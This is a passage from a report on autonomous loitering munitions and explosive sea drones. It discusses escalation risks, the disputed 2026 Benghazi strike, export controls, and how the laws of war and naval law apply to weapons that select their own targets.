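RAND calls the study exploratory, and Fukuda cautions that a wargame's outcome depends on its participants. One game cannot show whether the same players would have escalated with crewed forces. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), a newer experiment, put 107 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China and compared their choices with those of players simulated by language models. The two groups' choices were broadly similar, but some differed significantly. Those differences are a reason for caution about letting AI advise on strategy, but they provide little evidence of how governments would react to an autonomous munition.

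### Two automated systems facing each other

Some strategists fear that autonomous weapons could react to one another and quickly escalate a conflict into a "flash war", a term that appears in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this to a flash crash, which trading programs cause by reacting to one another. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped to stop the fall, but no one has the authority to pause both sides of a battle.

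Suppose two navies keep autonomous explosive boats on either side of a disputed line, and each programs its boats to attack any uncrewed craft that comes within 500 metres. Both navies consider the rule defensive. One boat's rudder jams, it crosses the line, and a boat on the other side attacks it. Other boats come within range and attack in turn.

Each boat destroys itself when it attacks, so the fighting stops when the boats on patrol run out, unless replacements arrive. If a person decides whether to send them, leaders have a chance to find out about the rudder first, which they may not have if software launches them automatically. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that an accident could quickly become a full-scale war if several countries had policies of automatic retaliation. For expendable weapons, automating the decision to launch therefore looks more dangerous than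 automating the choice of target.

These weapons are also fairly slow. Fukuda writes that loitering munitions, unlike missile defences, leave time for people to take part in decisions, and expects them to carry a lower risk of escalation. A munition flying at 120 kilometres an hour takes five minutes to cover ten kilometres. That is plenty of time for an operator with a working link to veto an attack, but very little for two governments to work out what is happening.

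Burgess Laird makes a similar point about political leaders in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). He argues that fighting at machine speed would leave leaders less time to exchange messages or consider ways to de-escalate, and that a state that fears a sudden attack may strike first. He also worries that weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity could respond to an enemy's restraint as if it were weakness.

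Slow weapons can cause this last problem too. Suppose an army launches a loitering munition at 11 p.m., an hour before a ceasefire begins. The munition can fly for nine hours and has no link to its operators. It could still attack a truck at 7 a.m., and the other side would have good reason to think the army had broken the ceasefire. A time limit set before launch would prevent this, but only if the commander knew a ceasefire was coming.

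In Laird's most serious scenario, NATO uses swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic. Russia's nuclear forces may depend on some of the same radars and command networks, so Moscow could interpret the attack as the start of a campaign against its nuclear arsenal. Munitions that home in on radars are well suited to such a mission. But Laird acknowledges that Russia already sees American precision weapons as a threat to its nuclear forces, and a missile that a person aimed at the same radar would cause much the same alarm.

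### Accidents that look like attacks

In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Poland's government called the incursion deliberate, Russia denied that it had planned to hit targets in Poland, and Trump suggested that it might have been a mistake. NATO aircraft shot down some of the drones, and the crisis did not escalate further. The dispute did not require autonomous weapons, because observers on the ground cannot tell whether a drone on a preset route has gone astray or is flying as programmed.

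Autonomous target selection would make such a dispute harder to settle. If the weapon sent back no data, the government that launched it may not know why the weapon attacked. An aggressor could blame the software just as a government whose weapon had malfunctioned would, so an honest government might struggle to persuade anyone that it had not meant to attack.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) observes that accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have not led to escalation. It adds that nuclear-armed states have spent vast resources on avoiding unintended escalation. Armies are unlikely to take as much care with thousands of cheap munitions.

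Existing rules for avoiding incidents at sea also fit uncrewed boats badly. Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran a wargame on the problem. Breaking Defense reported that he found some agreements require precautions an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as keeping lookouts, while others cover only crewed vessels. A captain who sees an uncrewed boat approaching may therefore have no agreed way to tell bad navigation from an attack.

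### Who launched the boats at Benghazi?

On 22 November 2026, explosive boats hit the Russian corvette *Merkury*, a small warship, at a dock in Benghazi in eastern Libya, and it capsized and sank. Another boat hit a cargo ship outside the port. Magdy (2026) reports in *Suspected Ukrainian sea drones hit Russian warship at Benghazi naval base* that nobody immediately claimed responsibility. Two military officials from the force that controls eastern Libya told him that the boats had come from a base run by Ukrainian forces in western Libya, where a rival government is based.

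The next day, President Zelenskyy ended the uncertainty about who had attacked by saying Ukrainian forces had used seven drones, as reported in PBS News' *Zelenskyy hails Ukraine's attack on a Russian warship* (2026). But Ukraine's security service contradicted the Libyan officials about the launch, saying a "mothership" had carried the boats to the area and launched them at sea. It did not name the ship or give its position. Albania's foreign ministry denied a third claim, circulating online, that the launch took place in Albania, about 530 miles to the north.

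Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Did Ukraine Use A Mothership To Launch Its Sea Drone Attack*, think Ukraine more likely than not used a mothership. They warn, however, that Ukraine would have good reason to mislead people about the launch, since it might want to protect a country that had helped. The eastern Libyan officials have an interest in blaming their rivals in the west, and Albania, a NATO member, has an interest in staying out of the war.

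Reports differ on the number of boats, and none of the counts shows where they started. The eastern officials said that defenders destroyed at least four and that two hit the warship. Including the one that hit the cargo ship, that makes at least seven, consistent with Ukraine's figure of seven. A Libyan television channel reported that defenders had destroyed at least 12 others, which would make Ukraine's figure far too low.

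Russia could retaliate against the wrong party if it is mistaken about the launch site. It might strike western Libya if it believed the eastern officials, or end up in a confrontation with NATO if it believed the Albanian story. The eastern government announced a joint investigation with Russia, whose ship was the target. The UN condemned the attacks, called for an investigation and warned that Libya must not become a battleground for foreign conflicts, according to AFP's *UN condemns drone attacks off Libya, urges investigation* (2026).

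None of this depends on whether the boats chose their own targets. Even if remote pilots had steered every boat, investigators would still have had no captured crew to question about the launch. Autonomy could make an attacker harder to identify if it lets a boat operate without a communications link, because the boat would then exchange no signals that investigators might trace to an operator.

In *Caught in the Undertow*, Baker (2025) expects uncrewed vessels to become more common in "gray zone" operations, which are hostile acts short of open war. She argues that states can easily disguise such acts at sea and may misjudge how strongly a victim will respond, though she does not think escalation is inevitable. Crewed operations can be deniable too. German investigators blame the 2022 sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines on a team working from a yacht, but they took almost three years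 to secure the first arrest.

### Why exports of cheap electronics are hard to control

As more states and armed groups acquire these weapons, investigators have more suspects after an anonymous attack. Export controls can slow the spread, but they work best on products with few makers and few legitimate buyers, such as complete missiles. The Nvidia computer in Russia's Molniya drones, by contrast, is a civilian product that costs several hundred dollars, according to The Insider.

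After the Zaporizhzhia strike, Nvidia told reporters that it could not track each device once it had been resold. Earlier that month, it had responded to the discovery of a computer in a Russian cruise missile by saying "we cannot track products after they are sold", according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*. It also promised to act if it found a customer violating American export controls. Nvidia has an interest in stressing how little it can do, but tracking these computers is difficult because factories, universities and hobbyists all have ordinary uses for them and can resell them.

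*NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* (Leong, 2026) describes the module as intended mainly for commercial robotics and similar work. American restrictions on AI chips focus on the far more powerful processors used in data centres. Governments could extend these restrictions to small modules, but they would have to check a huge number of harmless sales, and a weapon maker might get by with another company's computer.

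Software is even harder to control. Fukuda points out that many autonomous systems have no physical form, which makes their spread much harder to limit than that of nuclear weapons. An army that has trained software to recognise trucks can copy it onto every munition it owns, or give it to an ally without sending anything through customs. Governments can still license complete weapons and make parts slower and more expensive to obtain.

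Markings on a recovered part can help investigators trace it. Markings on the computer in the cruise missile indicated that the computer was made in March 2025, after Western governments had imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia. But a part that anyone can buy is poor evidence of who built the weapon. This hardly mattered in Zaporizhzhia, because Russia was already attacking the city. If investigators found the same kind of computer in the remains of a boat that had hit a tanker in peacetime, they would learn very little from it about who had sent the boat.

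## What do the laws of war require of the people who launch one?

The laws of war place duties on states and people, so a commander cannot hand those duties to a munition whose software picks the target. States agreed on this in Geneva in 2019. No rule bans autonomous weapons as a class, but the commander must apply distinction, proportionality and precautions to a strike even when she may not know what the weapon will hit, when it will strike or who will be nearby. She may well be able to do so over an empty firing range, but it is doubtful that anyone could over a busy town.

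### Which rules bind whom

The fullest written version of the three rules is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states. Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain and France have joined it. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel, Turkey and India never signed. Several countries outside the treaty are leading makers of loitering munitions.

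Customary law still binds these countries. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. According to the ICRC's online casebook, the customary rules on the conduct of hostilities also apply in civil wars, so they covered the fighting in Libya in 2020. Boulanin and colleagues cite corresponding rules in the ICRC's study of customary law for distinction, proportionality and the main precautions.

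States disagree more about the details. In a talk published by IIHL (2021), a humanitarian law institute, an Israeli military speaker accepted that customary law requires certain precautions but noted disagreement over how closely the customary rule matches the treaty's Article 57. So an American and a Russian commander who launch the same munition at the same truck have much the same basic duties, but the American has more room to argue about their scope.

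The treaty's rules on attacks protect civilians on land, including from weapons that arrive by sea. Naval law adds rules for when a boat attacks a ship.

### Applying the rules to an unknown target

*Additional Protocol I of 1977* sets out the rule of distinction in Article 48. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A grain merchant's lorry may therefore be a lawful target while it carries shells to the front and stop being one after it delivers them. Software that recognises only the lorry's shape cannot determine whether it is a lawful target at a given moment.

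Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks, including any not directed at "a specific military objective". Legal and military experts at a workshop in Stockholm disagreed about how specific the objective has to be (SIPRI, 2023). Lawyers have traditionally understood the phrase to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified. A commander who sends a munition to find any army truck has not identified a particular truck. Some experts thought the phrase could also cover a class of objects, such as tanks. Others warned against grouping separate targets, because Article 51 also forbids bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one.

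The United States takes the broader view, arguing that a commander may use an autonomous function to attack specific targets that she did not know about when she activated the weapon. The condition is that the weapon applies force only to targets that fit a set profile, within a set area. But if a profile for army trucks also fits grain lorries, confining the weapon to that profile does not confine it to military objectives.

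Articles 51 and 57 both contain the rule of proportionality, and Article 57 also requires precautions. The people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must also warn civilians if circumstances permit and, when several targets offer a similar advantage, pick the one whose destruction is likely to endanger civilians least.

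The operator of a piloted munition can verify a truck by looking at it, but the commander of an autonomous one has to verify more general facts, such as whether any civilian vehicles in the area fit the target profile and whether anyone lives beside the road. Her judgement about the attack depends on her assumption that those facts will still be true when the weapon strikes.

### Can someone make the judgement in advance?

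Proportionality is particularly hard to settle in advance because it compares civilian lives with military advantage, and no formula converts one into the other. If software made the comparison, someone would have to enter beforehand how many civilian deaths a truck was worth. The answer could change within an hour, for example if the truck was carrying ammunition to a battle that had just ended. Boulanin and colleagues report that many experts accept statistical tools as an aid to this judgement but not a replacement for it.

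Jensen (2020), by contrast, argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out, and that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. He also argues that the duties fall on everyone who plans or decides on an attack, from junior officers to senior commanders, so they still apply when no person fires the weapon.

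Jensen borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot flies to a target in bad weather and cannot see it. She relies on her briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance, and does no legal analysis of her own. Armies regard such attacks as normal, which is a good argument against requiring the person who releases a weapon to verify the target personally. The example is a weaker defence of autonomous target selection, because a targeting team that included a lawyer had already reviewed the pilot's particular target, while nobody has reviewed the truck that a searching munition finds.

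States disagree about how long before an attack the human judgement can be made. SIPRI describes one group that wants it reasonably close in time to the use of force. The United States and Britain see no general legal obstacle to an earlier judgement if the technology and circumstances allow it. Some participants in the workshop thought the present limits were only technical and would recede as software improved. But even with better recognition software, a commander at noon would not know who will be on the road at two o'clock. The software would have to assess those people itself, and whether a machine may do that is already disputed.

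The law requires commanders to decide in good faith on the information reasonably available to them. It does not require certainty, and an honest mistake is not necessarily a violation. According to SIPRI, states and experts appear to agree that a strike resulting from an error nobody intended or foresaw is not a violation if the attackers took sufficient care, but they have not agreed how much care is sufficient. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty, a commander with even slight doubt about a target's identity must seek more information. A commander with no link to her weapon can do this only before launch.

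The workshop's participants listed what she should know by then. She should understand:

- what kinds of people or objects the weapon could attack
- what would trigger or prevent a strike
- how the surroundings might affect the weapon
- how and when she could intervene
- what bears on whether the attack is lawful
- how likely the weapon is to malfunction or misidentify a target

Several of them argued that requiring the person launching the weapon to know in depth how engineers had programmed it would not be feasible. That seems right, but she does need to know about particular faults. If the software confuses milk tankers with fuel trucks, somebody has to tell her before she sends the weapon over a road that leads to a dairy.

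### What counts as one attack?

The duties to verify the target and weigh civilian harm apply to each "attack". Under Article 49, any act of violence against the enemy is an attack, whether offensive or defensive. This definition leaves open whether an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when the weapon is launched, when it finds a target, or when it strikes.

The United States has suggested that firing a weapon once might be only part of an attack, and that activating one might not be an attack. Some of the workshop's participants replied that "every shot is an attack". Boulanin and colleagues think the attack starts when someone activates the weapon, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is then in direct danger, even before the sensors detect it. They draw on a 1982 survey in which military lawyers took a similar view of mines.

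Suppose a commander sends a munition to search a district for one army truck. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it will find a truck on an open road, where the strike would harm no civilians. There is a 10% chance that it will find one outside a clinic, where the strike would kill five. The average number of civilian deaths she should expect is:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

If the launch counts as the attack, she weighs destroying one truck against an average of half a death. But if the attack is the strike itself and the truck is outside the clinic, someone has to weigh destroying it against five deaths. A commander could in good faith find half a death acceptable and five excessive. Proportionality is not really a matter of averages, but the example shows how judging at launch can understate a terrible outcome by averaging it with harmless ones.

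Treating many strikes as one attack has a similar effect. If the commander launches 20 such munitions and each hits a truck, she can expect to destroy 20 trucks and kill an average of ten civilians. If she judges the operation as a whole, the trucks destroyed on open roads help to justify the strikes at the clinic, which they would not do if she judged each strike separately. Judging the operation as a whole does not remove her duty to take feasible precautions. If she knows about the clinic and can exclude the streets around it, she should do so rather than accept an average that includes strikes there.

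If every strike needs a fresh human judgement, a weapon that selects its own target without a link to an operator could never be used lawfully, even over an empty desert. At the other extreme, if the launch is not an attack, some of the duties that apply to attacks may begin only when nobody can carry them out any more. The treaty partly fills that gap by requiring "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, but that duty is vaguer than the rules for attacks.

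Treating activation as the start of the attack has the advantage that the duties apply to a commander while she can still decide not to launch. But armies may not like that the duty to call off the attack would then last from activation to impact, which for a loitering munition could be hours.

### Does the law forbid a weapon that nobody can recall?

Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. It does not specify to whom this must become apparent, or require the attacker to keep watching. *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Musco Eklund, 2020), a study for Sweden's defence research agency, found that leading participants in the debate disagreed over whether operators must always be able to cancel an attack.

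The best argument against a general duty to build recallable weapons is that armies have never had such a duty. Nobody can call back an artillery shell. Jensen quotes the researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace the inability to abort back to "the first time a human hurled a rock in anger". Guided weapons have had the same limitation for decades. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) describes an American anti-ship bomb that steered itself by radar in combat in 1945. Lawyers usually understand the duty to cancel an attack as applying only while cancellation is still possible, which for a shell means until the gunner fires.

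Supporters of this view also point out that a machine might cancel an attack itself. Germany has argued that people need not have physical control at every moment if they have sufficient assurance that the weapon will act predictably and lawfully, and that a weapon may deactivate itself. Despite his comparison with shells, Jensen argues that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to information from outside or from their own sensors. The radar-seeking Harpy would meet this requirement only in part, because it breaks off when the radar goes silent but not when civilians arrive.

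The best argument against treating a searching munition like an artillery shell is that people have much longer to walk into danger after launch. A shell might fly for 45 seconds, in which a person on foot can cover about 60 metres. During a two-hour search, someone could walk in from a village ten kilometres away. The gunner also chooses where the shell will land and can have an observer check that place just before firing. The commander of a searching munition would have to check everywhere it might strike and keep those places clear until it did.

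A loitering munition sent to look for trucks may strike long after launch, at a place its commander does not know in advance. A warning received after launch would be most useful when both conditions hold. A long flight alone does not distinguish the munition from a cruise missile, which can take an hour to reach a building, and armies do not regard every such missile as unlawful. But the missile's commander can study the building beforehand and attack at night if it is an office that empties at six.

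Opponents of unrecallable weapons add that the duty to cancel would mean little if an army could escape it by buying weapons that send back no information. Some participants in SIPRI's workshop concluded that developers must preserve the user's ability to intervene. Others thought a missing fail-safe was only one factor for the commander to consider when choosing a weapon, and that the weapon might still be lawful in limited circumstances. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to the laws of war, interprets the rule as requiring attackers to take account of changing conditions as well as earlier estimates of civilian harm.

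The text alone probably does not forbid every weapon that cannot be recalled after launch. A total ban would be hard to reconcile with the use of shells and missiles, and the drafters could have written one if they had wanted it. But a commander must take feasible precautions when she chooses a weapon. If she expects civilians to come and go during a long search, and has a munition she can recall over a working link, choosing one she cannot recall would be very hard to defend. If she has no such munition, she may have to shorten the search or not launch.

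### Legal review before an army adopts the weapon

Before anyone launches a munition, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to SIPRI, this duty has not become customary law, so it binds only parties to the treaty. Many other states regard such reviews as good practice, and the United States conducts them under its own policy. Jensen concedes that states do not always strictly observe the duty. Article 36 does not require states to publish their findings.

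Reviewers have to ask whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. They also consider the rules against unnecessary suffering and severe environmental damage, and any treaty on that type of weapon. According to SIPRI, they examine the weapon's expected effects, how it reaches the target and its intended use, among other things. For an autonomous munition, they would need to test how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones in the weather and traffic in which the army plans to use it, and what it does when its sensors or navigation fail.

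The law sets no minimum accuracy, but participants in SIPRI's workshop agreed that a "predictably unpredictable" weapon would be unlawful, and several gave the example of one that attacks everything that moves. Most real designs are harder to judge, because a munition that is safe over a desert may be indiscriminate in a town. Reviewers can approve it for use only in the desert, but a commander has to know about that condition and follow it.

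Even a simple test needs a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the software wrongly flags fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, reviewers would have to test it on about 3,000 representative civilian vehicles without a single false flag. This is because, if the software makes no errors on *n* vehicles and errors are independent, reviewers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. An error-free test on 300 vehicles would only show that the rate is below about 1%, which is ten times the limit.

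A software update can make that result out of date. Engineers might release a new version every month to recognise trucks under new camouflage, and the change could also make the software worse at recognising buses. Article 36 does not specify how large a change makes a weapon "new". Repeating the full review for every small correction would be slow, but reviewing only the first version would soon leave the software in use unreviewed. Reviewers can quickly test each update on recorded images. But if engineers adjust the software until it passes on those images, the test is no longer good evidence of how it will perform elsewhere.

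Weapons that keep learning after launch are harder to review, because the version that strikes may differ from every version the reviewers tested. At least a handful of SIPRI's participants considered such weapons indiscriminate by nature. A few others argued that learning could make a weapon more reliable if reviewers had tested that ability beforehand. Jensen would require follow-up reviews for weapons that adapt on the battlefield. That could work for an aircraft that returns to base between missions, but not for a loitering munition that changes during its only flight, since it destroys itself before anyone can review what it has learned. An army could avoid the problem by locking the software before launch and using data from earlier missions only to develop the next version, which it could then test.

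A commander keeps all her duties even when a weapon has passed legal review. The review may establish that the weapon can be used lawfully in some circumstances, but she still has to judge whether she can use it lawfully in the attack she is planning.

### Ten minutes over an empty military zone

Suppose an enemy air-defence radar is operating somewhere inside a large, fenced training area. Reconnaissance drones have watched the area all day and seen no civilians. The nearest civilian radar is far away and transmits a different kind of signal. A commander launches a radar-seeking munition that she cannot recall. It will search for ten minutes and, if it finds nothing, crash inside the fence.

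An air-defence radar is military by nature, so its status will not change during the search, whereas a lorry's might. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a user activating a weapon can sometimes assume that everything matching such a profile will be a military objective. If there is only one radar, the attack satisfies even the narrow view of a "specific military objective", because the commander has identified the object and lacks only its exact location.

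Proportionality is also straightforward. She expects almost no civilian harm no matter where inside the fence the radar is, so it makes little difference whether the attack begins at launch or at the strike. As precautions, she should confirm that the area is still empty just before launch and that a navigation error is unlikely to carry the munition over the fence.

Medics could still arrive, or the radar's crew could try to surrender, and she would have no way to stop the strike. But the risk is small over ten minutes, and a volley of rockets would carry a similar one, so the launch is probably lawful. If she let the munition search for nine hours, her observations would go out of date, and she would need guards at the fence or a link to the weapon to justify the same assumptions.

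### Two hours over a town road

Now suppose the commander wants to destroy army trucks that sometimes pass through a town. She sends an image-guided munition to search the main road for two hours and attack the first vehicle that its software classifies as an army truck. Again, she has no link to the munition. This scenario is plausible. Of the 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts catalogued, manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas, although most of the 24 were supposed to need human approval for a strike.

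If 200 civilian vehicles use the road in those two hours and the software has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false flag is again about 87%. If no army truck came, the munition would probably attack a civilian vehicle. The law sets no percentage at which such an attack becomes indiscriminate, but a commander who knew of this risk could hardly claim to be directing the weapon only at military objectives.

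Even if the weapon recognised targets perfectly, the commander would still have to judge proportionality. An army truck might pass a school as the children leave, or stop beside a bus, and she cannot make one judgement that fits both those moments and an empty stretch of road. If she judges the whole search by the average case, she ignores the times and places where a strike would clearly be excessive, but if she judges it by the worst foreseeable case, she should not launch.

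She would also have to explain why she could not take better precautions, such as using a piloted munition, waiting to strike the trucks on an empty road outside the town, or attacking their depot if that offers a similar military advantage and endangers fewer civilians. Her best defence would be that jamming ruled out a piloted munition and that the only other way to stop the trucks was to shell the town. That might make the munition the less harmful choice, but it would not make the attack lawful, because the law forbids both options if both are indiscriminate.

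The launch would almost certainly be unlawful. It could be lawful if the commander could close the road to civilians and keep it closed, or if an operator had a live picture and enough time to check each truck and its surroundings before allowing a strike. The ICRC has proposed new law that would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. That would not settle this case, because an army truck is military by nature but could still be next to a school bus when the munition detects it.

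## Which further rules apply when the weapon is a boat?

A loitering munition is plainly a weapon, but an explosive boat might also count as a ship, and ships have rights that weapons lack. A warship may cross another country's coastal waters, is immune from that country's police and courts, and may attack the enemy in wartime. A torpedo has none of these rights, and its users must make sure it becomes harmless if it misses. Lawyers disagree about whether uncrewed boats can be warships, though they disagree less about boats that blow themselves up.

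Other rules differ at sea too. Neutral ships sail through the waters where navies fight. After a battle, attackers have duties towards enemy sailors in the water.

### Can a boat with nobody aboard be a warship?

Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and carries external marks of its nationality. A commissioned officer must command it, and it must be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". Russia and Ukraine have joined the convention. The United States has not, but regards much of it as customary law.

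Uncrewed boats can easily meet the first two conditions, so the dispute is about the officer and the crew. Britain registered 23 uncrewed craft as vessels in 2021 alone, according to Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025) in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, and any navy can paint a flag on a hull.

*From technology to law* accepts that an officer can command a boat from shore, but interprets "manned" as requiring people on board. On that view, an empty boat is never a warship, however closely an operator controls it. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German professor of international law, disagrees in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*. He traces the definition of a warship to the campaign against privateers, private crews whom governments licensed to plunder enemy shipping. States abolished privateering in 1856 and in 1907 set conditions for turning merchant ships into warships.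 He concludes that the definition requires a crew under military discipline, wherever that crew is. Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024), in *The Warship's Remote Operator*, make a similar argument, and the US Navy's legal handbook also accepts remote crews.

The argument from history is persuasive, since an officer who steers a boat from a bunker is under the same discipline as one on a ship's bridge. Its weakness is the word "manned", which Nasu and Letts think excludes uncrewed craft in its ordinary sense. But they found no evidence that the drafters of 1907 meant to exclude such craft, as the question had not come up.

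A boat that chooses its own targets is harder to fit into the definition of a warship. Imura, in *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*, counts a boat as a warship if a person steers or supervises it, but not if it operates without human involvement, because a commander must be aware of what is happening under her command. Cheema and Sarandinaki would regard the person appointed by the state as the master of a fully autonomous vessel. That would settle whom to hold responsible, but an officer who cannot find out what her boat is doing commands it only formally.

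Much of this dispute may not matter for explosive boats. The second edition of the Newport Manual, a guide to naval law from the US Naval War College, classes the expendable boats that Russia and Ukraine use as weapons rather than warships. Nasu and Letts expect the classification to depend on the designers' intention, so a boat meant for a single use would probably count as a torpedo. Ukraine calls its boats naval drones or weapons, and there is no public evidence that it has registered them as ships.

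*From technology to law* objects that nothing in Article 29 excludes a vessel because it is expendable. A British raid in 1942 supports this objection. The Royal Navy packed the destroyer HMS *Campbeltown* with explosives and rammed it into a dock at Saint-Nazaire in occupied France, and the ship was still a warship on the way there. But it had a captain and crew, and its designers had meant it to fight and return.

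The test of design intent is harder to apply to the American Corsair. The United States used three as explosive boats against Bandar Abbas, while another rescued a downed F-16 pilot near the Strait of Hormuz, as Altman (2026) reports in *Navy's Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight*. If the same model can do both, each boat's status may have to depend on how the navy has equipped it for a particular mission.

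### What the classification changes

An uncrewed boat could also be a government ship without being a warship. The table sets out the main consequences of each classification.

| | Warship | Other government ship | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity from other states in peacetime | Yes | Yes, if on non-commercial service | Not as a weapon, but perhaps as government property |
| Innocent passage through foreign coastal waters | Yes, though some states demand notice or permission | Yes | No |
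| Right to attack in wartime | Yes, and to stop and search merchant ships | No, except in self-defence | None of its own, but armed forces may use it lawfully |

Innocent passage means travelling through a country's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from its coast, without threatening its peace or security. If an explosive boat counts as a weapon, taking it through those waters without consent would violate the country's sovereignty. If it counts as a warship, the coastal state could still argue that its passage is not innocent because it is full of explosive and can attack by itself. Nasu and Letts suggest a compromise in which coastal states accept the passage of autonomous vessels whose targeting systems are switched off. Those states would need some way to check that the systems are off.

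Immunity can also depend on ownership. In 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea while an American ship was recovering it. Nasu and Letts argue that China had no right to keep the glider, whatever its legal category, because it belonged to the US government. An enemy in war does not have to respect that immunity. *Iran Claims to Have Captured a Saronic Corsair Sea Drone* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that Iran claimed in December 2026 to have captured a beached Corsair. If Iran and the United States were still at war then, American ownership would not have protected the boat.

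The right to attack matters more for the vessel that launches an explosive boat than for the boat itself. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* explains that only warships may carry out attacks at sea in a war between states. A navy can therefore launch an explosive boat from a frigate as it would a torpedo. If Ukraine used a merchant ship to launch the boats that hit Benghazi, the launch would be legally doubtful even if the target was lawful. Ukraine can avoid that problem by launching from its own coast, just as an army can fire missiles at ships from a beach.

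Ukraine sank the Russian warship *Merkury* in the Libyan port of Benghazi. Libya is not a party to the war, and the law of neutrality forbids hostile acts in neutral waters. Many naval lawyers accept a narrow exception when an enemy is misusing a neutral port, the neutral state cannot or will not stop it, and the threat is serious and immediate. Whether Ukraine could rely on that exception depends on what the *Merkury* was doing in Benghazi, not on how Ukraine's boats chose their targets.

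### Two manuals, only one of them up to date

Much of the law of naval warfare is old or unwritten, so navies rely on manuals in which experts restate it. The best known is the San Remo Manual, completed in 1994 by lawyers and naval officers who did not foresee explosive uncrewed boats like Ukraine's. It is not a treaty, but it gained wide acceptance and influenced many national manuals, as Dahl (2026) describes in *International Military Manuals as Sources of Law or Guidance for Best Practice*.

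A group of experts began to update the San Remo Manual in 2019, but the pandemic disrupted their work, according to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual launching the drafting phase of the project*. The experts also disagreed, and Heintschel von Heinegg recalls considerable opposition at one meeting to counting some uncrewed systems as warships. He and several others, frustrated by the slow pace and the limits on what they could change, left to write the Newport Manual, which appeared in 2023. Those who stayed relaunched the San Remo project and worked through an initial set of rules in September 2025, according to the UK government. They had not published a new edition by early December 2026.

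James Kraska, who co-wrote the second edition of the Newport Manual (2025), summarises its changes in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025). The manual classes explosive boats as weapons. It also now states that an autonomous vessel can operate independently of human decision-making and still be under the command of an officer ashore. This goes further than Imura would, and much further than *From technology to law*. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, thought uncrewed craft were unlikely to qualify as warships at all.

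The manuals also differ in how much they restrict navies. The San Remo Manual forbids a blockade if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The Newport Manual does not accept this rule as customary law. It aims to restate the law as states practise it, not to improve it, but navies with many ships produce most of that practice. *From technology to law* warns that major naval powers could settle the status of sea drones for everyone else. SCSPI, a Chinese think tank, made a similar complaint about the US Navy's handbook in *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*. China has its own interests in these waters, but the complaint has some merit where only a few states have published an opinion.

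### A law of automatic weapons from 1907

States had already tried to regulate weapons that strike without a human decision at the moment of attack. The limits they agreed in 1907, in Hague Convention VIII, deal mainly with contact mines. The convention does not require anyone to choose which ship a mine will hit. Instead, it limits how long the weapon may remain dangerous after people lose control of it:

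- An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour of the people who laid it losing control of it.
- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless when it has missed its target.

States must also take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow. The convention's text covers only contact mines and torpedoes, but its principles have become customary law for modern mines too. In 1986 the International Court of Justice relied on those principles to find that the United States had acted unlawfully by laying mines off Nicaragua without warning shipping.

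The convention may cover an explosive boat that loses contact, but only if the boat counts as a torpedo or a mine, and the convention defines neither term. Suppose an operator loses the link to a boat 30 kilometres from the warship it is targeting, and the boat's engine stops. If the boat is a torpedo, the convention requires it to become harmless once it has missed its target, but it has not exactly missed, because it never reached the target. The San Remo Manual's rule is more useful here. It requires a torpedo to sink or otherwise become harmless when it has completed its run, and a boat whose engine has failed for good has surely completed its run. If the boat is instead like an unanchored mine, it must become harmless within an hour of the operator losing control.

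The convention's reasoning applies to a drifting explosive boat more clearly than its wording does, because a fishing crew that hits the boat faces the same danger as one that hits a drifting mine. *From technology to law* therefore proposes that uncrewed boats neutralise themselves within an hour of the operator losing control or oversight, and that one-way boats do so after missing their target. It presents these as rules states should adopt, not as existing law.

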